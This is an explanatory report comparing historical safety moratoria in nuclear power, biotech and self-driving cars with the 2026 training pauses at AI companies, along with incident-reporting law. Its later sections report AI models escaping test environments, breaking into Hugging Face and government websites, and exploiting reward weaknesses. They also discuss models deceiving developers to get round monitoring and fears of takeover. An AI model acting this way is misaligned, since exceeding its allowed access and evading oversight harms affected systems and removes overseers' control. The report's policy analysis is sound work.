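Investigators found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC set up an office to study such malfunctions, tightened the training of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles.

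Most of these changes also applied to reactors already running, so the NRC did not need a licensing pause to learn from the accident. But the pause gave its staff time to write the new rules, and it meant that new reactors started up with some of the changes in place.

### Had the decline already begun?

American orders for nuclear reactors had collapsed several years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, although people often blame the accident for ending the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* mentions a statistical association between the accident and a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and warns that one disaster could stall AI in the same way.

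| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued | Full-power licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |

By September 1974, electricity companies had postponed 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. From 1975 to 1978, they ordered 13 and cancelled 37. The 1973 oil embargo had pushed up electricity prices, so customers used less than the companies had expected, and inflation made it harder to borrow for plants that took a decade to build.

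The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the first 100 cancellations. Companies cited weaker demand for about half of them and trouble raising money for 44. They cited regulation for 37 or 38, but never as the only reason. They cited nuclear power's shrinking cost advantage more often in later years, but the other reasons were spread fairly evenly from 1972 to 1982. If the Three Mile Island accident had been the main cause, companies should have cited regulation much more often after 1979. Still, these were the companies' own explanations, and stricter rules were one reason reactors became expensive.

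Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident. Most therefore came after it, and cancellations rose from an average of about nine a year in 1975–1978 to 12 a year in 1979–1982. The accident may help explain why orders never recovered after falling from 42 to two, but it cannot explain the fall itself.

The largest estimate of the damage comes from Poberejsky and Gex (2024), who calculate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had replaced fossil fuels. They start from the goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. But companies had only ever ordered 259 reactors, and cancellations were already outpacing new orders before the Three Mile Island accident. The figure is therefore an estimate of deaths from fossil fuels, and most of it has little to do with a licensing pause of less than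 a year.

The claim that halts erode skills is more plausible. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*, the NRC issued no construction permits for power reactors from 1980 onwards and did not license new projects again until 2012, under a different procedure. Two of the reactors licensed that year, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original budget. Few American engineers had built a reactor before. But their inexperience resulted from three decades without orders, and the pause accounts for very little of that time.

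### The shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors, which had to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months. As each one stopped, national or local politicians withheld their consent for it to restart. By May 2012 none was running, though no single order had closed them all. Two operated again from July 2012 to September 2013. The next restart came in August 2015, after a new regulator had written stricter standards.

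Within days of the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors shut for three months. An eighth was already out of service. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the country's reactors, overturning an earlier plan to close them all by about 2022. In May 2011 its expert commission on reactor safety reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. The government nevertheless closed the eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut down in April 2023.

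### Effects on prices and health

Fossil fuels replaced most of Japan's nuclear power, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people had died because they could no longer afford enough heating. Prices rose by up to 38% in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, and by much less elsewhere. Neidell and colleagues used this difference to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use and the number of deaths in very cold weather.

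"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle", a 2019 working paper, estimated the deaths caused by higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. It found at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population. This was slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that researchers had attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima. The paper concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

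This conclusion rests on the wrong comparison. The benefit of closing the other reactors was the chance of preventing another accident, which the death toll from the first one cannot measure. The comparison no longer appeared in the abstract when the study was published in a journal in 2021. The estimate also depends on the price of imported gas and oil, which was unusually high for most of those years. The government could have protected poor households by subsidising their heating. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

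*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), the best-known study of the phase-out, identifies air pollution as the main harm. Jarvis and colleagues trained a model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers then estimated how much the extra pollution raised nearby residents' risk of death.

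An early version of Jarvis and colleagues' *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* estimated that the phase-out caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicised. The paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. These figures value each death at nearly $8 million, and a lower value would give a much lower total. The version published in 2022 estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

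The result also depends on what the closures are compared with. Several of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway under the plan that Merkel's government had overturned. The study assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the closures. If the closures encouraged the country to build more, they did less harm than the study suggests.

Even so, the German closures are hard to justify on safety grounds. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion, well over double the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. The closures would then pay for themselves only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years or so, with two accidents on that scale. At the same rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have one about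 every 700 years.

Many Germans would not accept this way of deciding. In a 2015 survey cited by Jarvis and colleagues, 81% supported the phase-out. The estimates are also for permanent closure. At the same yearly rate, the original three-month moratorium would have cost €0.75 billion to €2 billion.

### Changes of policy in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently reversed restrictions on nuclear power. President Trump signed executive orders in May 2025 to speed up licensing, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since issued new regulations and proposed others for advanced reactors. In January 2026 New York's governor told state agencies to plan for 8.4 gigawatts of nuclear power, and in April New Jersey lifted restrictions that had blocked new plants for 50 years, according to the National Law Review. The owner of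 the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, is preparing to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center, according to the NRC.

In February 2025 Japan dropped its official aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 the company that owns the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another plant, the fifteenth in the country to return to service. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. In January 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake, but by then companies were dismantling the reactors.

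These reversals probably owe more to rising demand for electricity than to new evidence about safety. Three Mile Island's owner, for example, decided to reopen it after Microsoft agreed to buy the power.

### Did slower self-driving cars cost lives?

Some critics of caution make a similar argument about self-driving cars. More than 278,000 people died in American traffic accidents from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have created national rules for the technology. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer concede in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but argue that introducing the cars sooner would have saved many lives.

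Their argument assumes that the cars were already safer than human drivers, which nobody could have known in 2018. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. At the 2018 pace of testing in California, that would have taken more than 130 years. Companies could learn faster from minor crashes, which are much more common. Waymo's figures now show far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but its driverless cars drove most of the miles in that data after 2022.

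The argument also holds only if companies could have put enough cars on the road to affect the number of deaths. If self-driving cars had covered 1% of American miles from 2018 to 2024 and caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would have saved about 2,200 lives. If early models had been 50% more dangerous than human drivers, they would have caused about 1,400 more deaths. But 1% of American driving is about 32 billion miles a year, about 3,500 times what test cars covered in California in the year to November 2023.

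The argument against delay is stronger when it includes future deaths. If self-driving cars eventually cover half of all miles with 80% fewer deaths per mile, delaying the whole rollout by a year would lead to about 16,000 more American deaths. Even a short delay would therefore be serious, but total testing grew after the 2018 crash, so there is little sign that the suspensions caused one. Expanding too quickly can also cause delay. Cruise expanded quickly, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and never again carried paying passengers without a driver.

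### Conditions for restarting

The cost of a halt depends heavily on how long it lasts, so the conditions for restarting matter. A halt can come with a task, someone responsible for completing it, and a date for reviewing progress, or it can continue until circumstances change.

The NRC's 2012 halt is a good example of the first kind. A court had ruled that the agency had not properly examined the dangers of storing used fuel at reactor sites for long periods. The NRC stopped making final licensing decisions, leaving 28 applications on hold, until it had completed a new environmental review. According to Utility Dive, it kept reviewing the applications during the halt. It set a two-year deadline for the environmental review and met it.

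California's 1976 law barred new reactors until somebody solved the problem of nuclear waste, which the state had no power to do. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent repository for the waste. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) identifies the lack of a federal repository as a main reason for such state laws, the first of which came years before Three Mile Island.

| Halt | What had to happen | Who was responsible | Date set | Result |
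|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Agreement on how to work safely | Organisers of the Asilomar conference | Early 1975 | Over in seven months |
| US reactor licences, 1979 | Safety reforms | NRC | June 1980, set during the pause | Low-power tests from February 1980; full power from August |
| Offshore drilling, 2010 | New safety rules | Interior Department | End of November 2010 | Over in October |
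| US reactor licences, 2012 | Study of waste storage | NRC | September 2014 | Over in about two years |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | New review procedure | US government | About 12 months | Took 38 months |
| Virus research funding, 2025 | New policy, then guidance | US government | September 2025 for the policy | Still in force in early December 2026, as far as is publicly known |
| German reactors, 2011 | Safety review | German government | June 2011 | Review done on time; reactors never restarted |
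| Japanese reactors, from 2011 | New standards, then local consent | Regulator, companies and local politicians | None | First lasting restart in 2015; many still closed |
| New reactors in California, 1976 | A solution for nuclear waste | Federal government | None | No permanent repository after 50 years |

The halts with end dates were mostly shorter, but this does not prove that the dates shortened them. Governments set dates for problems they expect to solve, and nobody in 1976 could have promised a nuclear waste repository by 1978. Halts in virus research also twice ran past their end dates. In the halts that ended roughly on time, those waiting to resume work had much more influence than virus researchers. They included electricity companies with finished reactors and oil companies with idle rigs.

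Germany met its deadline, but the safety review did not determine whether the reactors restarted. A deadline is of limited use unless the government also says in advance which findings would let work resume. The rule for a late review also matters, because companies have a reason to stall the review if the halt lapses automatically, and their opponents have a reason to stall it if the halt continues.

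### Overreaction or a cheap lesson?

Critics of halts argue that officials will stop too much for too long, because an official who allows a second accident may lose their job, but nobody blames them when coal smoke kills a pensioner. Germany is the critics' best case. It closed reactors that its own experts had found better protected than Fukushima, which probably caused hundreds of deaths a year. The critics can add that the lessons of Three Mile Island were applied to working reactors without closing most of them. They would fix known faults one at a time and let everything else run.

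Supporters of halts can cite Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before a valve stuck at the Pennsylvania plant, one had stuck at a reactor of the same make in Ohio. Shutting down the few reactors of that make for a month in 1977 and retraining their operators might have prevented the accident. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and the whole industry lost public support. A halt is least disruptive when a technology is young, because few people depend on it and engineers have few machines to fix.

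The critics' best reply is that an early halt may also delay everything that comes later, as in the self-driving example. That depends on whether the field can make up the lost time. Biologists seem to have done so after their short, narrow moratorium of 1974. Catching up is much harder after years without work, when experienced people have retired.

Supporters of a longer halt also have to explain what people would learn from it. The Kemeny Commission took about six months to investigate Three Mile Island, and the NRC resumed licensing within a year of the accident. Keeping finished reactors idle for another five years would have cost a great deal and probably revealed little more about what went wrong.

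## AI companies after the 2026 Hugging Face breach

The halts that followed the AI incidents of 2026 mostly lasted a few weeks, and only two companies are publicly known to have taken part. After Three Mile Island, by comparison, American regulators held up every new reactor for about a year.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

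Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that OpenAI had since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

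OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, and then decided task by task what could resume. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this pause on 18 August, after it had ended. At that time, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

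The next day Axios reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later the public learned that Anthropic had also paused, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents that came to light in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

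On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission during a test. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn pointed out that the safeguards OpenAI had announced a month earlier had evidently not been enough. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its second halt, a delay to its next model's pretraining. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as intended.

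| Halt | What stopped | What carried on | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Some training of unreleased models | Released models | New safeguards of its own choosing |
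| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | Released products | A confirmed repair, and further attempts to break the system |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Current models | Better security and alignment |

### What did not stop

OpenAI kept developing products during its summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It later announced Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had been one of the company's reasons for slowing down. None of the four halts took away a product that customers were already using.

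As far as is publicly known, Google, Meta and xAI did not pause any training, although Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. No Chinese developer is known to have paused either. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment".

Some of these companies may have paused without saying so. Nvidia stopped its self-driving tests in 2018 several days before the press found out, and OpenAI and Anthropic revealed their summer pauses only afterwards. But a secret pause can't reassure the public or encourage a competitor to stop.

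### Do the stated reasons hold up?

OpenAI slowed down in the summer first because of the breach and later because of the evidence about Astra. The two-week pause began in late July, but OpenAI did not decide until the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, according to its statement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding about Astra can explain why some work stayed on hold, but not why the pause began.

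OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. That may be true, since OpenAI might have introduced some of them anyway. The pause seems more likely to have been a direct reaction, because by OpenAI's own account the company stopped work immediately after the breach.

The Astra part of the halt is unusual because OpenAI had promised it in advance. The company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical threshold. Most of the halts in other industries had no such rule, so officials had to decide what to stop during a crisis. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, and could change the policy at any time.

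Amodei said that no incident caused Anthropic's November delay, and nothing public contradicts him, but the summer's incidents probably contributed indirectly. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to meet a higher safety standard, and in September Amodei had named the Hugging Face breach as one of two things that convinced him AI companies should slow down. Outsiders also can't check whether the training would otherwise have begun in November, and large projects often start late for ordinary reasons.

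### A petition and nine hours in September

The summer's incidents prompted "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it. Nolan reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

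The letter may have encouraged Anthropic to pause, but it can't explain OpenAI's first halt, which began as soon as the company discovered the breach. The letter also called for a way to halt work later, not for an immediate stop.

The heads of the leading companies went further on Saturday 12 September. That morning Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the other was the Hugging Face breach. He conceded that the breach had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the breach "had happened to them".

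Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, replied an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction in the evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

None of them promised to stop a particular activity. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Altman said that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could have been. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to Huamani.

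### The White House's answer

The letter and Amodei's essay both relied on help from the US government, which did not want a slowdown. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the companies were seeking regulations that suited them or trying to influence the midterm elections.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was voluntary and created no binding rules (Kanchwala,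 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

Some members of Congress wanted much more. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and other lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But at the end of November, Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the states had led AI regulation so far.

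### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in a second essay, which also outlined a federal law. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

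Anthropic also promised to trial a 14-day delay between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. If such models came three months apart and all this research had to wait, the delay would lengthen each cycle by about 15%. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same delay would lengthen it by nearly half. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic most when AI was improving fastest, although the company could reduce the effect by using its older models during the delay.

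On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called movable limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because such a limit restrains a company only if someone else decides when to move it. But requiring companies to show safeguards could still delay a careless one, provided an outsider judged the evidence.

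### Was this a moratorium?

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning in the summer and nearly all work with its most capable models in September. Anthropic stopped some training in the summer and later postponed the start of a new model. The three finished halts lasted between about eleven days and several weeks. Each company acted on its own authority and decided when it had done enough to restart.

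Together, these voluntary suspensions did not amount to a moratorium. The reason is that when four of the most powerful people in AI publicly agreed in 2026 to go slower, they did not name anything that all their companies would stop. The biologists' letter of 1974 had no legal force either, but it listed two types of experiment, and laboratories around the world held off on both until the Asilomar conference.

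The 2026 halts were also narrower in that no AI company is known to have paused only because of another company's incident. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer after their own models had broken into real systems, though OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look. In 2018, by contrast, Toyota and Nvidia stopped testing self-driving cars because of Uber's crash, although their own cars had not hurt anyone.

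Anthropic's November delay looks more like Paul Berg's decision in 1971 to give up his tumour virus experiment. Berg also stopped as a precaution, and his decision applied only to his own laboratory. Other researchers moved ahead, and within three years Berg was asking everyone to wait. Amodei is already asking for the same, but so far only some of his competitors support him, and they have not agreed on terms.

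### Did the companies share a flaw?

The case for a wider halt was stronger than after most accidents because other companies also use the kind of training involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced the trouble partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A model can learn to earn these rewards in ways its developers never intended, including harmful ones. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

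As in the worked example, a second company's failure makes a shared flaw much more likely. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence than a second plane crash, because a company that searches its records will often find incidents. But when two companies independently have similar failures and blame them on similar training, their competitors have good reason to check their own models.

Some of the causes were specific to individual companies. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and its staff had missed warnings. In late June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. Meta's incident happened because an outside testing company had set up a system wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.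 Better supervision might have prevented much of the damage even if every company's training had the same faults.

This evidence would have justified a short halt by every company that used similar training, while each one checked its test environments. No such halt happened, so something other than the evidence must explain the narrow response.

### Why the other companies kept going

Competition is one factor in how AI companies weigh a delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. He also wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

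Safeguards also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitored. But competition did not stop the two companies from pausing. It probably had more effect on how long they paused and which work they exempted.

The lack of an identifiable victim may have made the incidents easier to ignore. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people don't tolerate airline crashes "but we do tolerate significant AI failures". A death might well have increased the pressure on Congress. But this explanation does not fit the earlier cases very well. China froze robotaxi expansion after a breakdown that hurt nobody, and none of the four broad halts compared earlier had a famous victim.

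A better explanation is that no American authority had clear power to stop AI training across the industry. Developers did not need a licence to train a model, whereas operators need one to run a nuclear reactor. The companies could not easily agree among themselves to stop, either. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of them, alleging that their public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement.

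But people who hoped that a warning shot would bring a moratorium needed officials willing to halt training, as well as a law that let them do so. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government with that view would probably have left a power to halt training unused, much as the FDA let most gene therapy trials continue after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

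### Were the companies protecting themselves?

Many critics thought the companies wanted a slowdown for their own benefit. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a pause brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that advocates of open models, which are cheaper and easier to customise, also feared that new rules would give the leading companies too much power. Gavin Baker, another investor, thought Amodei was sincere but said that his proposals would benefit Anthropic's business in the long run.

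Dave Karpf distrusted the companies for a different reason. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objected to letting the leading company decide how fast the whole industry should move. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Although both men distrusted the companies, Sacks wanted less regulation, while Karpf wanted regulation that the industry did not control.

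The companies' best reply is that they made some sacrifices without waiting for anyone else. Altman said that OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before it dealt with safety. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The November delay also answers part of Sacks's challenge, because a company that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

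It is only a partial answer, because six weeks is a modest sacrifice for a leading company, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but thought it doesn't always do so. He was more worried that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example also required it to race towards superintelligence, which encouraged others to race too.

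A slowdown could protect the leading companies or shrink their lead, depending on the rule. A limit on the most capable models would bind the leading company first and let its competitors catch up. Audits and evaluators that cost every company about the same would burden small companies more. Amodei's outline contains both kinds of rule, so critics could reasonably support the limits on speed while opposing audit requirements for small developers.

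Even if the critics are wrong about the companies' motives, distrust matters because everyone has to rely on the companies' word. Around the time of OpenAI's September incident, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Kahn could not get OpenAI to comment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding as it goes.

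## Planning the response to a serious AI incident

Steven Adler wanted AI companies to slow down in predictable ways instead of deciding as they go. For an accident, that means agreeing in advance on what companies must report, who investigates, who can make other companies stop, and what conditions allow them to restart. So far, lawmakers have mostly dealt with reporting.

### What companies must report

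Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm. Companies can follow the code to show that they are obeying the law.

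California's governor approved that state's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". FindLaw reproduces the definition from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, and the chapter on reporting has a similar one. Both cover four events:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
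- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definition but a shorter deadline, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

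| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Whom it covers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | The same |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyberattacks, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
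| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or a safety agency |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to halt | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None |

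The Hugging Face breach was probably not a critical safety incident under California's definition. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it would count only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company to get round its controls. Even then, the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The EU code covers serious cyberattacks that injure nobody, including those that happen during a model's development. OpenAI has signed the code, so it probably had five days to report the breach. The European approach is better at preventing a second accident, because officials hear about a dangerous fault before it has killed anyone.

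California's reports also contain less explanation than those under the EU code. They give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Under the EU code, the first report covers the chain of events and a later one analyzes the root cause. The developer must also send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

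None of these laws requires anyone to warn other developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, and officials will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. New York's will begin in 2028. The history of gene therapy provides a strong argument for sharing more, because most reports of patients' deaths and illnesses went only to the FDA, which generally had to keep them confidential.

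According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July amendment postponed most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028 and did not change those for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Sharing near misses

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A developer has to mention near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting. No American law requires developers to report near misses.

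Three Mile Island is the best argument for doing more to share warnings, because nobody had told its operators that a valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio. In AI, if OpenAI had told its competitors about the suspicious activity its monitoring flagged in June 2026, Anthropic might have searched its own records a month sooner. But OpenAI's staff did not think the warning was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it.

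Airlines already share this kind of information. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes a group that American airlines, unions and government agencies set up in 1997 to look for signs of danger before a crash. Its members agreed early on not to compete on safety. Pilots and other workers can also report mistakes anonymously and without punishment. In the best-known scheme, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, receives the reports and removes the names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

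The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, recommends a system in which AI companies must report severe incidents by law and can report near misses voluntarily. A trusted intermediary would pass on the lessons without naming the company.

Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and competitors might recognise a company from the type of model it describes. Legal protection for prompt reports would therefore matter more than removing names. That protection should exclude incidents that injure people, so that companies cannot use the near-miss scheme to avoid responsibility for them.

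### Who investigates

After the breach of July 2026, OpenAI investigated its own models with help from Hugging Face. A company knows its systems best, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. Cruise's employees, for example, did not tell the regulator that their taxi had dragged a pedestrian.

An independent investigator like the NTSB would avoid some of this conflict. The NTSB does not write or enforce the rules, so it can criticise the regulator too. It lets the companies involved contribute their technical knowledge, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. An investigator of AI incidents would need similar protection, as well as the power to demand a company's records and a preserved copy of the model.

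The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, much longer than an AI company's competitors would wait for findings. Investigators of an AI incident could work faster because they can run the same model thousands of times to see when it misbehaves, which isn't possible with a crashed car. They could first publish an interim finding on whether other companies are likely to have the same fault, and take longer over the rest.

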